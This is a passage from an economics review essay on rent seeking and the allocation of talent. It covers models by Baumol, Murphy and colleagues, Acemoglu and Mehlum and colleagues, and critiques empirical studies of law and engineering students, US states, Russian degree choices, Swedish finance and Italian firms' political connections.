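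The same reform does more good in a country that is not yet in the trap. It raises the tipping point from 0.67 raiders per farmer to 1, or from 40 percent of the population to 50 percent, so it would take a larger influx of raiders to start the slide. The reform also makes a crackdown more likely to succeed in a country already in the trap. Under the old tipping point, a campaign that cut raiders from 60 percent of the population to 45 percent would fail, because people would drift back into raiding when it ended. Under the new one, the remaining raiders would take up farming.

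Most of Baumol's proposals, such as making losing plaintiffs pay both sides' legal costs, slightly change the payoff of one activity. In his account, a small change in payoffs shifts some effort toward productive work. In the farm economy it may shift none, and someone who judged the reform by its immediate results would wrongly conclude that payoffs do not matter.

### Officials and innovators

Murphy and colleagues distinguished private rent seeking, such as theft and litigation, from public rent seeking, in which officials extract money through regulation and corruption. They argued that public rent seeking harms innovators more than established manufacturers, which already have their permits. Innovators still need licences, import quotas and other things that only the government supplies, and they tend to lack a lobby, cash for bribes and collateral to borrow against.

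Innovative projects are also slow and risky, so officials can wait to see which ones succeed before demanding money. Suppose a new factory costs 40 to build and has an even chance of returning 100 or nothing. It is worth building because the average return is 50. If officials demand 30 from every factory that succeeds, the average return falls to 35 and nobody builds one. Officials might prefer to promise to take less, since they collect nothing if no factories are built. But the promise is hard to believe, because they could still demand 30 once a factory succeeds, and its owner would rather pay that than lose 100.

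Public rent seeking can therefore slow growth even if it attracts no able people. A potential innovator may instead go into an established line of business, which depends less on things officials can withhold.

Murphy and colleagues supported these claims with examples from Peru, Equatorial Guinea, post-communist Russia and African agriculture. *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (2026), a progress.org wiki entry on their paper, rightly treats the examples as illustrations rather than as a test of the claims.

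### How past choices shape present rewards

Acemoglu found a similar pair of outcomes in his model of bribery and used it to ask how a society arrives at one or the other. Let *p* be the proportion of people who seek rents. An entrepreneur produces a basic output *k* plus an amount *x* that depends on investment, which costs *c*(*x*). An entrepreneur who meets a rent seeker keeps only a share *q* of output. On average the entrepreneur earns

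(1 − *p* + *pq*)(*k* + *x*) − *c*(*x*),

and a rent seeker earns

(1 − *p*)*R*(*p*),

where *R*(*p*) is the bribe and 1 − *p* is the chance of finding an entrepreneur to pay it.

Entrepreneurs and rent seekers both earn less as rent seeking spreads. Entrepreneurs pay bribes more often, and they invest less because they keep less of what an investment brings in. Rent seekers find fewer entrepreneurs to take bribes from, and each entrepreneur may pay a smaller bribe. Acemoglu showed that the economy has at least three equilibria if entrepreneurs earn more than rent seekers when nobody seeks rents but less than them at some higher level of rent seeking. One equilibrium has no rent seeking. If there are exactly three, another has a lot of it, and the one in between is unstable. Everyone, including the rent seekers, is better off in an equilibrium with less rent seeking.

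Acemoglu pointed out that the rent-seeking trap can remain even when people differ. It is more likely when many people could do either productive work or rent seeking. If nearly everyone is suited to only one, as in Baumol's jigsaw puzzle, few people switch when the relative rewards change, so fewer others are drawn to follow them.

In a second version of the model, people choose a career once, at the start of their adult lives, so the proportion of rent seekers changes only as old people die and young people replace them. If a country already has many rent seekers, production is poorly rewarded. Young people therefore become rent seekers too, which keeps the rewards for production poor for the next generation. If a country with the same laws starts with few rent seekers, young people choose production instead. Young people's expectations about what others will do can affect the outcome only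 near the tipping point.

Lifelong careers also slow the escape from rent seeking. In the farm economy, suppose one person in forty retires each year and the government persuades every newcomer to farm. The proportion of raiders would take about 16 years to fall from 60 percent to the tipping point of 40 percent, or about seven years with the better courts that raise the tipping point to 50 percent. Newcomers who expect the government to give up before then have less reason to choose farming.

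Baumol attributed differences in payoffs to differences in rules. In Acemoglu's model, payoffs also depend on what careers earlier generations chose, so two countries can have identical rules and different payoffs. This makes Baumol's historical evidence harder to interpret. If societies that reward production have more producers, the rewards may have attracted the producers, or the producers may have raised the rewards. Acemoglu acknowledged that it is almost impossible to use such a correlation to distinguish his theory from Baumol's. He suggested looking for cases in which an outside influence changed people's occupations and checking whether the rewards then changed.

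### Whether esteem follows occupation

Acemoglu thought prestige might depend on past choices too. Young people learn from the role models around them and compare themselves with their neighbours, so a common career carries less stigma. People who have committed to a career may also come to think better of it, because disapproving of one's own work is uncomfortable.

His example comes from the historian Henri Pirenne, who argued that the arrival of Islam in the Mediterranean in the eighth century largely stopped trade between Christian Europe and the rest of the region. Merchants disappeared from much of Europe, and attitudes to trade turned hostile. Attitudes stayed favourable in Venice, Amalfi and other Italian towns that kept trading through the Byzantine Empire, despite pressure from the Pope. When trade revived from the twelfth century, merchants regained respect elsewhere.

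In the Italian towns, by contrast, people respected trade even though the Church disapproved of it. But merchants there were presumably growing rich as well as numerous, and people may simply have admired their wealth. Acemoglu offered the case only to illustrate that the occupations people choose can influence which occupations their society esteems. If they do, a historian who explains a society's careers by its contempt for trade, as Finley did for Rome, may have mistaken a consequence for a cause.

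### When effort makes the rules

People can also deliberately change the payoffs by changing the rules. Acemoglu imagined a vote on whether to enlarge the police force that catches officials taking bribes. A larger force would make rent seeking less attractive to the young and, unless it was very expensive, would benefit society as a whole. But existing rent seekers would lose. If voting costs nothing, the proposal passes if they are less than half of the population and fails if they are more.

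In the farm economy with lifelong careers, the slide into raiding begins once raiders pass 40 percent of the population. Farmers still have a majority until raiders reach 50 percent, so they can vote for protection before then. After that, the country needs a stronger reform, and fewer people are willing to vote for it.

This obstacle depends on people being unable to change careers. If raiders in the trap could become farmers at once, they would have good reason to support a reform that raised their income from 4 to 10. They oppose it because they have spent years learning to raid and would farm badly. A government might therefore reduce their opposition by paying for retraining or buying them out, though the prospect of payment could attract more people into raiding beforehand.

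Existing rent seekers share with reformers an interest in keeping newcomers out, because they earn more when they have fewer competitors. They would therefore support a rule that barred newcomers but left them alone, such as a hiring freeze in a corrupt customs service. Acemoglu doubted that such rules are easy to design. Where they are possible, a society could reduce rent seeking gradually, but it would have to let the present generation of rent seekers keep its takings.

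Most rules are not decided by popular vote, and the people who gain from them can spend money to keep them. Suppose a licensing rule earns ten officials 10 each and costs 1,000 businesses 0.15 each. Society has a net loss of 50, but each official would pay up to 10 to keep the rule, while no business would pay more than 0.15 to remove it. The ten officials can also organize more easily than the 1,000 businesses, and they can use their gains from the rule to pay for defending it. People whom the rule has kept from starting a business may not know that they have lost anything.

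Baumol's advice to change the rules is still sound if someone other than the rent seekers has the power to act on it. But that reformer has to consider who gains from the present rules, how much they can spend, and whether they could reverse the reform afterward.

### When rent seekers innovate

Baumol counted new ways of capturing rents as a kind of innovation. In *Destructive Creativity*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003) asked what happens to an economy when extortionists improve their methods. Their examples include the criminal gangs that controlled 40,000 Russian businesses in 1994 and the kidnappers of oil workers in Colombia and Nigeria. Ransom insurance made kidnapping even more profitable, because insured companies can meet higher demands.

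Their model, which they describe as essentially the one from 1993, has a fixed number of entrepreneurs who become either producers or "parasites". Each parasite approaches one firm, and only the first to reach a given firm collects extortion money. If a producer's output is *y*, its profit margin is *g* and the extortion share is *e*, the producer earns *gy* when left alone and (*g* − *e*)*y* after paying. With one parasite for every producer, each parasite collects *ey*. A trap exists if parasites earn more than producers at that point, which requires *e* to be more than half of *g*.

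Suppose a firm earns a profit of 40, and a parasite can extort 30 of it. If everyone produces, everyone earns 40. In the rent-seeking trap, there are three parasites for every producer. The producer keeps 10 and the three parasites share the other 30, so everyone earns 10.

If the parasites find a method that raises the extortion payment to 35, they at first earn almost 12 each on average, and producers are left with 5. Producers then become parasites until there are seven parasites for every producer and everybody earns 5, so the new method halves the parasites' own income. It also makes a country outside the trap more vulnerable, because the slide into the trap now begins at one parasite for every seven producers instead of one for every three.

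This result depends on free entry. A single gang that could exclude rivals would keep its gain from the better method, at least while its victims stayed in business. Mehlum and colleagues add that parasites can survive the ruin of local producers if they have another source of income, such as oil, foreign aid or the drug trade. In a separate comparison of countries, they found that natural resources reduced growth only where institutions were bad.

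Better methods of production have the opposite effect in their model. If the profit on the same output rises from 40 to 50, incomes in the trap rise from 10 to 20, and the number of parasites per producer falls from three to one and a half. They concluded that everyone, parasites included, gains when producers become more efficient and loses when parasites do.

The first half of that conclusion is less general than the second. If the exposed crop in the farm economy becomes worth 12 instead of 10, raiders still leave farmers only 4, so they now take 8 from each farm. The number of raiders per farmer rises from 1.5 to 2, and everyone still earns 4. The models disagree because farmers lose all the extra profit to additional raiders, while producers in the other model keep it even when they meet an extortionist. Better production helps a trapped society only if producers can keep some of the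 improvement.

A trapped society may still escape. *Predator or Prey* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) adds extortion to a model of industrialization. In this model, a poor society can grow out of the trap if its flow of new entrepreneurs is high, but never leaves it if the flow is low.

### When progress favours capture

Many technologies help people both produce wealth and capture it from others. High-frequency traders use fast computers to make it easier for other people to buy and sell, but also to detect large orders and trade ahead of them. Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, modelled how firms divide their effort between production and capture as technology improves.

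Each firm in the model has a rival. Its profit is

own surplus × (1 − share the rival takes) + rival's surplus × share the firm takes.

Suppose a new technology doubles the surplus that every firm creates with a given effort. Another hour of production now creates twice as much, but another hour of capture also brings in twice as much, because the rival has twice as much to take. Firms therefore divide their effort as before. Suppose instead that the technology makes every firm better at capture. Another hour of capture now brings in more, and another hour of production brings in less because the rival takes more of the result, so firms shift effort towards capture.

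A technology that improves both production and capture therefore increases the share of effort going to capture, even if it improves production far more. This holds when the technology reaches the whole industry. If only one firm becomes better at production, it shifts effort into production, because its rival has no more output to capture than before.

In a numerical example, Glode and Ordoñez give each firm 25 units of effort. At a level of technology *t*, putting *s* units into production creates a surplus of *ts*/(1 + *s*), and putting *x* units into capture takes a share *tx*/(1 + *x*) of the rival's surplus. Solving their equation for several levels of technology gives these results:

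| Technology *t* | Effort spent on capture | Output per firm | Output without any capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 15.3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.97 | 19.7 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Output grows more slowly than it would without capture, and it falls slightly at the end even though every firm has better technology. Firms gain nothing from the effort they put into capture, because each loses as much to its rival as it takes.

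The fall in output is the most striking result but also the least robust. It happens only when firms are taking more than nine-tenths of each other's surplus, which firms in most real industries would not tolerate. The example also assumes that a firm can achieve most of its possible output with little effort. A firm that spends 12 of its 25 units on capture still produces about 97 percent of what it could, so capture barely reduces output until it is extreme. The shift of effort towards capture does not depend on these numbers.

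Whether progress shifts effort towards capture depends on how the prize is determined. Glode and Ordoñez derive a general condition: progress shifts effort towards capture if it raises the reward for a little more capture by a larger percentage than the reward for a little more production. Their basic model meets this condition because whatever a firm creates is available for its rival to take. The result reverses in another case they describe, where the amount a firm can capture does not depend on what its rivals produce and technology improves production more than capture.

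If firms learn to make twice as much with the same effort but a government grant stays the same size, lobbying for the grant becomes less worthwhile compared with ordinary work. If the government instead sets the grant at a fixed percentage of the industry's output, the grant doubles too, and lobbying remains as worthwhile as before. The same is true of lawsuits when courts award damages according to what the defendant can pay.

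Glode and Ordoñez conclude that making production more efficient will not by itself draw effort away from capture. It still raises output, because the effort firms put into production achieves more. To change how firms divide their effort, a government has to make capture less profitable, for example by taxing its returns, penalizing it or strengthening property rights.

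## Statistical tests on countries, careers and firms

Making capture less profitable will raise output only if talented people respond to the change in payoffs and the work they move into adds more to the economy than the work they leave. Either condition can hold without the other. Lower pay in law might send many able graduates into engineering firms that have little for them to do. Or lawsuits might badly damage businesses, but if hardly anyone chose law for the money, lower pay would change little.

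Researchers have looked for evidence in data on countries, American states, students, bank employees and firms. Most of their studies bear mainly on one of the two claims.

### The 1991 regressions

Murphy and colleagues ended their 1991 paper with a test of the second claim. No figures existed on how many talented people in each country became entrepreneurs and how many became rent seekers, so they used UNESCO data on college enrolment in 1970. They took the share of students in engineering as a measure of talent going into entrepreneurship, and the share in law as a measure of talent going into rent seeking. They estimated how these shares related to growth in income per person between 1970 and 1985.

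The full sample has 91 countries. In the average country, about 10 percent of students were in engineering and 9 percent in law. Murphy and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, because small countries often send their students abroad and may keep less reliable statistics. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. By convention, researchers treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error.

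| | 91 countries | 55 countries with over 10,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineering**, allowing only for income in 1960 | 0.054 (0.027) | 0.125 (0.037) |
| **Law**, allowing only for income in 1960 | −0.031 (0.025) | −0.065 (0.049) |
| **Engineering**, with further controls | −0.010 (0.023) | 0.054 (0.034) |
| **Law**, with further controls | −0.024 (0.020) | −0.078 (0.040) |

The first coefficient implies that a country with 20 percent of its students in engineering grew about half a percentage point a year faster than one with 10 percent. Over 15 years, that would leave it about 8 percent richer. The same difference in law students implies growth 0.3 points a year slower, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

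The estimates for law are much less definite than Murphy and colleagues' description of them. They wrote in their abstract, without qualification, that countries with more law students grow more slowly, and they concluded, "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth." But none of the four coefficients for law is quite twice its standard error. The closest is −0.078, from the smaller sample with the further controls. Taken at face value, this is a large effect. Moving from the lower quartile of those countries (3 percent of students in law) to the upper quartile (10 percent) would slow growth by about half a percentage point a year. The data are also compatible with an effect close to zero.

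The result for engineering is stronger, but it depends on what else the regression includes. When Murphy and colleagues added further controls for private investment, primary schooling, government consumption, and revolutions and coups, the engineering coefficient in the full sample fell to slightly below zero. Countries with many engineering students also invested more, sent more children to school and had lower government consumption. These differences account for all of the original relationship in the full sample and a little over half of it in the smaller sample.

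It is hard to know which version to believe. If able engineers start firms and buy machinery, investment is part of how they raise growth, and controlling for it hides some of their effect. If a competent government promotes schools, investment and industry together, leaving out the controls attributes some of the government's effect to engineers. Students may also choose engineering because they expect industry to grow. Murphy and colleagues suggested that "some countries just do things right", but admitted that they did not know the underlying cause.

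Law students' share of enrolment, by contrast, had almost no relationship with investment. This surprised Murphy and colleagues, who had expected rent seekers to discourage investment. They suggested that the main harm might come from people becoming lawyers instead of innovators. Their model predicts this, but a direct coefficient of this kind also reflects any other characteristics of countries with many law students that the controls miss.

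A more basic problem is that enrolment figures do not measure students' ability. Suppose two countries each have 10 percent of their students in law and 10 percent in engineering, but the best school-leavers choose engineering in one country and law in the other. The model predicts very different growth rates for the two countries, but they look identical in the UNESCO data. Murphy and colleagues assumed that a popular subject would attract better students, which is plausible but untested. They acknowledged a further problem, which is that lawyers do different jobs in different countries.

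The regressions do not test the first claim at all, because they contain no measure of what law or engineering paid.

### Institutions and enterprise in American states

Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, examined whether states with better rules have more productive and less unproductive entrepreneurship, using data on the 48 contiguous American states. He measured productive entrepreneurship by venture capital per capita, patents per capita, growth in self-employment, and the rates at which all firms and large firms opened. He measured unproductive entrepreneurship by three per-capita counts of political and lobbying organizations in state capitals, and by a survey in which over 1,400 lawyers rated the fairness of each state's courts.

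His measure of the rules was an index of economic freedom, which gives higher scores to states with smaller governments, lower taxes and less regulation of labour. A difference of one point on its ten-point scale roughly separates the state ranked 15th from the state ranked 35th. After allowing for age, education, population density and the proportion of men, Sobel estimated that a state with one more point has:

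- $32 more venture capital per head, against an average of $82;
- 8 more patents per 100,000 people, or about 37 percent more;
- growth in self-employment 4 percentage points higher over five years;
- between 56 and 67 percent fewer lobbying organizations per head, depending on the count.

Sobel also ranked the states on every measure and subtracted each state's average rank for unproductive activity from its average rank for productive activity. Delaware came first on this net score and North Dakota last. The freedom index accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the net score. The net score is more closely related to household income than the freedom index is. Sobel concluded that he had confirmed Baumol's theory.

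The consistency across nine measures is impressive, but several of them are doubtful. Every state capital attracts some lobbyists, even in states with few people, so small states will tend to have more lobbying organizations per person. Rhode Island, Montana and North Dakota are among the four states with the worst scores for unproductive activity, while New York, Florida and Michigan are among the best. Sobel controlled for population density but not for population. Population is not the whole explanation, though, because Delaware is small and still scores well.

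The survey of courts measures fairness, which Baumol would have counted as one of the rules of the game. If states with low taxes also have courts that lawyers consider fair, that relates one part of the rules to another and doesn't show what entrepreneurs do. Self-employment is also a doubtful measure, since it includes people who could not find a job. Minniti and colleagues point out that many self-employed people are not entrepreneurs by choice, and they would class some of this activity as unproductive.

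The freedom index also doesn't measure the relative payoffs that Baumol's theory depends on. A low income tax, for example, lets both manufacturers and lobbyists keep more of what they earn. The causation may also run the other way, since interest groups lobby for the spending and regulation that lower a state's score. Sobel got similar results using earlier values of the index, but this does little to rule out reverse causation because states change their rules slowly and interest groups can last for decades.

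Some states have a lot of both kinds of activity. Colorado has the highest score for productive entrepreneurship and also scores well above average for unproductive entrepreneurship, as do Utah and Arizona. Sobel's model assumes that each person divides a fixed amount of effort between the two, so more of one means less of the other. But a growing state that attracts ambitious people could have more of each.

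### Institutions and the choice of degree

Students choose a subject before they have had any effect on the economy, so their choices test more directly whether payoffs attract talent. Natkhov and Polishchuk (2019), in *Quality of Institutions and the Allocation of Talent*, compared countries and found that where institutions are stronger, more students graduate in science and fewer in law, with the stronger relationship for law. They argued that this helps to explain why education often pays the graduate well but does less for the economy. A law graduate may earn a good income from transfers that make nobody else better off.

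Countries with strong institutions differ from others in many ways, including wealth and the quality of science teaching. Oil offers a more specific comparison because it greatly increases the wealth available for capture. Ebeke, Omgba and Laajaj, in *Oil, Governance and the (Mis) Allocation of Talent in Developing Countries*, studied the subjects that students chose in 69 developing countries. They found that oil wealth directs talent towards productive work in well-governed countries and towards rent seeking in badly governed ones. Oil companies' demand for engineers can't explain this difference on its own, because it should have drawn students towards engineering everywhere.

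This is what we would expect if students choose the fields that pay best. An engineer earns more from an oil boom when the government spends its revenue on useful projects, while an official or a well-connected lawyer earns more when they can take some of the revenue for themselves. But the comparison is between whole countries, and a badly governed country may also have poor engineering schools.

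Alexeev, Natkhov and Polishchuk (2024), in *Institutions, abilities, and the allocation of talent*, avoided much of this problem by comparing regions within Russia. Their data cover about 1.3 million students who entered university between 2011 and 2014 in 77 regions. Every school-leaver takes the same national examination, so they could use its scores to compare students' ability. They measured the quality of institutions with a rating agency's index of investment risk, and compared enrolment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics with enrolment in law and public administration.

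Students in regions with a better investment climate were more likely to study science or engineering and less likely to study law or public administration. The estimates imply that improving the investment climate by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a region and the average, raises enrolment in science and engineering by about 3 percentage points from a base of 36 percent. They also imply a fall of 0.8 points in law and public administration, from a base of 7 percent.

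Across the sample, higher examination scores were associated with less study of science and engineering and more of law and public administration. Alexeev and colleagues attribute this to Russia's generally weak institutions, which make rent seeking the better-paid choice for able people. In the 2011–2014 data, the average score among all students was 62 out of 100 in law and public administration and 60 in science and engineering. Their most striking illustration exaggerates this difference because it covers only students with free places, who in 2016 averaged about 81 in law, 71 in nuclear physics and 67 in aviation and space technology. Free places were scarce in law, so only very good candidates could get one. In the 2011–2014 data, they made up 24 percent of enrolment in law and public administration, compared with 90 percent in science and engineering.

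#### Who responds to better institutions

*Institutions and Allocation of Talent* (Natkhov and Polishchuk, 2012), an earlier draft on choices across countries, proposed a model in which more talented people are especially sensitive to institutions. The Russian data showed a more complicated pattern. Students with low scores hardly responded to differences in the investment climate. The response grew as scores rose, peaked at a score of around 85 for science and engineering, and then declined. Among students who scored 80, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the investment climate raised enrolment in science and engineering by about 6 percentage points from a base of 28 percent, twice the average effect.

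Alexeev and colleagues explain this with a model in which ability multiplies pay, but people also prefer some kinds of work to others. Suppose engineering pays 10 for each unit of ability and law pays 12. Three students, with abilities of 1, 4 and 10, would each give up 5 in pay to be an engineer.

| Ability | Engineering, including enjoyment | Law | Engineering after a reform |
|---|---|---|---|
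| 1 | **15** | 12 | **16** |
| 4 | 45 | **48** | **49** |
| 10 | 105 | **120** | 115 |

The least able student chooses engineering because the difference in pay is too small to outweigh her taste for it. The other two choose law. A reform then raises the pay for engineering from 10 to 11 per unit of ability. Only the middle student switches to engineering, because the most able student would still lose too much money by switching. If the reform had raised the pay to 13, all three would have chosen engineering.

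Murphy and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion, but only for careers in which earnings rise with ability at different rates. In the Russian model, a constant gap in pay per unit of ability is enough, because the total gap in pay becomes very large for someone with very high ability.

Few students score close to 100, so the estimates for the very top are less precise than those for the middle, and finding no response there does not prove that there was none. A degree is also an imperfect guide to a career. Alexeev and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 59 percent of Russian law graduates worked in law-related jobs, and that between 36 and 67 percent of those with first degrees in science or engineering worked in their field at that level.

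Studying law is also an ambiguous sign of rent seeking where property is insecure. Some of the extra lawyers in badly governed regions may help to raid businesses, but others defend owners against raids or guide firms through red tape. Bad institutions still cause a loss in the second case, because better rules would free those lawyers for other work.

Medicine was the only other large subject whose enrolment changed noticeably with institutions. It became more popular as they got worse, although the result was clear only with an alternative measure of institutions. Officials find it harder to prey on doctors, whose work is in steady demand and who can take their skills elsewhere. Medicine may therefore serve as a refuge, like the subsistence crop that raiders cannot steal in the 1993 model of the farm economy. Alexeev and colleagues also mention the informal payments that Russian doctors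 collect, which would make some of medicine's appeal a rent.

### Higher pay without more talent in finance

If talent follows pay, a large rise in pay should attract more talented people. Finance is a good place to test this because its wages rose so much. Böhm and colleagues report that Swedish finance workers earned about 10 percent more than other private-sector workers in the mid-1980s and 70 percent more by 2014. The increase in the United States was very similar.

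Swedish records show who took these jobs. Until 2007, nearly all Swedish men sat military tests at age 18 or 19. A written test measured logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and a psychologist interviewed each man for about 25 minutes to assess traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Both produced scores from 1 to 9, and the distribution of scores in the population stayed the same over time. For women, Böhm and colleagues estimated cognitive ability from school grades. These measures predate people's choice of career, so they cannot be a result of going into finance, as total years of education can.

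From 1990 to 2017, finance workers were always more than a third of a standard deviation above average in ability, and the gap did not grow. Men with the highest cognitive score were about 1.2 times as common in finance as in the rest of the private sector, and this ratio hardly changed. Men with the highest interview score were 2.5 times as common in finance in 1990 but only about twice as common in 2017. Including talented Swedes who had moved to financial centres abroad made almost no difference.

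Böhm and colleagues calculate that changes in skill, including education, could explain at most 20 percent of the increase in pay. They attribute up to half to rising profits that financial firms shared with their employees. Pay rose in nearly all of the 30 most common occupations in the industry, including secretaries and doorkeepers, whose jobs presumably had not begun to require exceptional talent.

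This result fits poorly with the view that talent goes where pay is highest. The share of the workforce in finance was stable, and Murphy and colleagues had argued that when places are limited, the ablest people will outbid everyone else for them. One explanation is that applicants can't simply bid for a job in a bank. People usually enter finance young, and Böhm and colleagues found signs that family ties and local connections help them get in. If so, higher pay benefits people who already work in finance or know someone who does, and talented outsiders are never offered it.

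Timing may also matter. Pay in finance began to rise in 1983, but the records of talent begin in 1990, so the comparison would not show an influx of able people in the 1980s. However, pay kept rising for more than two decades afterwards without attracting another influx.

The Swedish findings are easier to reconcile with research on elite graduates than they first seem. Célérier and Vallée found that a growing share of French engineers went into finance, and others have reported the same for graduates of Harvard and Stanford. In Sweden, the share of top engineering graduates who chose finance also rose, from about 1 percent in 1990 to 3 percent in 2014, but this increase was too small to change the overall level of talent in the industry. A study of finance alone would miss larger changes elsewhere. Over the same period, the share of these graduates entering information technology rose from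 under 10 percent to about 20 percent, while the share entering manufacturing fell from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

### Market leaders and politicians in Italy

Firms also choose between production and capture. A firm can defend its market by improving its product or by winning over the officials who issue permits. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (*Connecting to Power*, 2023) studied this choice in Italy, where local politicians may hold private jobs while in office. They matched social security records for all private-sector workers with the national register of local politicians, and counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one of these politicians.

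In the average industry, about 5 percent of firms were politically connected, but these firms accounted for a third of employment. Akcigit and colleagues ranked the firms in each industry and region by size and found that market leaders employed more politicians for every 100 white-collar workers than their competitors did, but filed fewer patent applications. They called this the leadership paradox.

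The pattern has at least two explanations. A market leader may have less reason to innovate, because a new product would partly replace its own sales, and more reason to seek protection, because it has more to lose. Alternatively, a large firm has many white-collar workers in sales and administration, so it may file fewer patents per head without having chosen connections over research. The number of politicians per head does not fall with size in the same way, which supports the first explanation, but the ranking alone cannot show that hiring politicians caused any firm to stop innovating.

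Akcigit and colleagues used close elections to study how political connections affect firms. They looked at similar firms that each employed a local politician before an election. They then compared the firms whose politician's party narrowly won with those whose politician's party narrowly lost. Luck largely decides which side a firm ends up on, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the election result. The firms on the winning side grew considerably more, but their productivity did not.

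This is the study's most convincing causal evidence, but it compares politicians in power with politicians in opposition, so it doesn't measure the value of hiring a politician in the first place. It also comes from places where elections are close. The firm clearly benefits, but Baslandze (2021), reviewing related research in *Barriers to Creative Destruction*, treats the lack of any productivity gain as a sign that firms use connections mainly for unproductive ends.

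The firms in effect share their gains with the politicians who help secure them. The politicians earned significantly more than their co-workers, and the premium rose with their political rank.

#### A gain today and a loss later

Connections can still help customers in the short run if they let a firm avoid pointless regulation. Suppose an established firm makes a product for 100 and a newcomer can make it for 90, but regulation adds 20 to the costs of any firm without political connections. If neither firm has connections, the newcomer wins the market because its cost is 110 and the established firm's is 120. If the established firm hires a politician, its cost falls to 100 and it keeps the market.

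Buyers are better off than they would have been with the newcomer, since the product costs 100 to supply instead of 110. But the cheaper method goes unused, so the next inventor can't build on it. Abolishing the red tape would have cut the cost to 90. Akcigit and colleagues include this trade-off in a growth model, where connections ease the burden on existing firms but make it harder for better firms to replace them. The case for connections resembles the case for Douhan and Henrekson's ingenious licence seeker, except that here the exemption keeps someone else out.

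Other patterns in the data fit the model. Industries where more firms have political connections have fewer new and young firms, and lower growth and productivity. New firms in these industries are also more likely to have connections than new firms elsewhere. Baslandze reports that established firms are most likely to employ politicians, and gain most from doing so, in industries with the heaviest regulatory burden. She also notes that the share of large Italian firms with connections to high-ranking politicians rose while Italy's growth declined.

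These industry-level patterns are correlations, without a comparison of close elections to support them. Connected firms tend to be large and old, so an industry that few new firms enter for reasons unrelated to connections, such as the cost of equipment, will end up with many connected firms. The national trends are weaker evidence still, since much else changed in Italy between 1985 and 2014. Comparing close elections shows what a favoured firm gains, but not how much growth the country loses.

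### What a profession gives or takes

A government that wants to redirect talent needs an estimate of how much each profession adds to or takes from other people's incomes. Lockwood and colleagues put the estimates they had collected into a model of taxation. In that model, the optimal marginal tax rates were negative on middle-class incomes and positive on high ones, because such rates draw people away from well-paid professions that tend to harm others.

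This advice depends on the estimates and on where people would go if their profession became less attractive, and both are very uncertain. Suppose each person working in finance costs other people 30. A tax that moves a banker into research that benefits others by 50 improves matters by 80, leaving aside any change in the banker's own income. If the same tax moves the banker into a branch of law that costs others 40, it makes matters worse by 10.

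There is better evidence on how people respond to payoffs than on how their responses affect everyone else. The abolition of China's imperial examinations remains the best test of how people respond, and the Russian data add a measure of ability. But the Swedish experience shows that high pay may not attract more talent, perhaps because outsiders struggle to enter well-paid fields. People's tastes, including any distaste for dishonest work, can also keep them in their current work.

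The effect on growth is much less certain. Kleven's 2025 study of entrepreneurs who moved abroad comes closer to measuring it than the 1991 regressions, but it estimates what productive people contribute rather than the losses from rent seeking. A comparable study of rent seeking would need a case in which able people took it up for reasons unrelated to the local economy's prospects, such as a change in the number of official posts. It would also need records of what then happened to other people's incomes.

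## Whether motives can be left out

At identical wages, some students in Côte d'Ivoire strongly preferred to work for the government and others strongly preferred not to. Anyone who predicts careers from payoffs has to decide what to do about such differences. Baumol put them to one side, which could mean that he held any of three views:

1. Motives hardly differ between societies.
2. Motives differ, but payoffs explain more of what people do.
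3. Motives matter, but governments can do little to change them.

Baumol rejected the view that motives hardly differ. He accepted that many medieval barons enjoyed fighting for its own sake, and added that "no modern capitalist is a purely economic man either". Taken literally, his central hypothesis, that the rules change and entrepreneurs' objectives do not, is hard to reconcile with this. It makes more sense as a claim that changes in the rules explain more of what happened than changes in objectives do, which is the second view. He also held the third view, which was his reason for taking goals as given.

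Baumol had little evidence for either view he did hold. His historical cases show ambitious people doing different work under different rules, but they include no separate measure of what those people wanted, so they can't show how much motives contributed. He cited nothing for his claim that governments fail to change preferences.

Baumol did not leave motives out completely. He described entrepreneurship as "the imaginative pursuit of position, with limited concern about the means used". A person who would never take a bribe does not respond when bribes get bigger. The theory therefore needs enough ambitious people with weak scruples, and how many there are depends on people's motives.

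### Behaving as if

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. His example was the hypothesis that a tree's leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given the position of its neighbours. This hypothesis correctly predicts that the leaves are usually denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. The leaves follow this pattern because they grow better where there is more light, not because they are trying to do anything.

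Friedman thought the same about firms. An owner may set prices by habit, without ever calculating which would be most profitable. Firms whose habits happen to bring in nearly as much profit as possible grow, while the others lose money and eventually close. The survivors behave as if their owners had done the calculation, and in this sense a tree is an optimizer too.

An economist who takes this approach needs to know only how behaviour responds to payoffs. Suppose each official has a price, *m*, which is the smallest bribe that official would accept. The share of officials who accept a bribe of size *b* is then

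*F*(*b*) = the share of officials whose *m* is no greater than *b*.

If 20 of every 100 officials accept a $100 bribe and 35 accept a $200 bribe, the economist can predict that doubling a $100 bribe will corrupt 15 more. She can make this prediction without knowing why the other 65 refuse.

She does need to know the officials' motives if the government plans to close its audit office. Many of the 65 will start to take bribes if they now refuse because they fear the auditors, but few will if they refuse because they think bribery is wrong. Both kinds of official behave the same way while the audits last, so she cannot tell from their record which kind she is dealing with. "As if" reasoning lets her predict behaviour as long as *F* stays the same. She cannot conclude from it that officials all want the same thing, or that their prices will stay the same under a new policy.

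Friedman accepted a limit of this kind. The formula for an object falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, and he regarded a statement of where the formula works as part of the hypothesis. Anyone who defends Baumol this way therefore has to say where the response to payoffs is stable. Citing Friedman won't settle the matter, because his essay supports several positions. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, calls the essay ambiguous and inconsistent, including on "as if" theories.

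The response to payoffs can change because a society comes to admire different things, because an incentive alters people's motives, or because a job begins to attract different people. Critics of the payoff view have raised all three possibilities.

### Esteem and the start of modern growth

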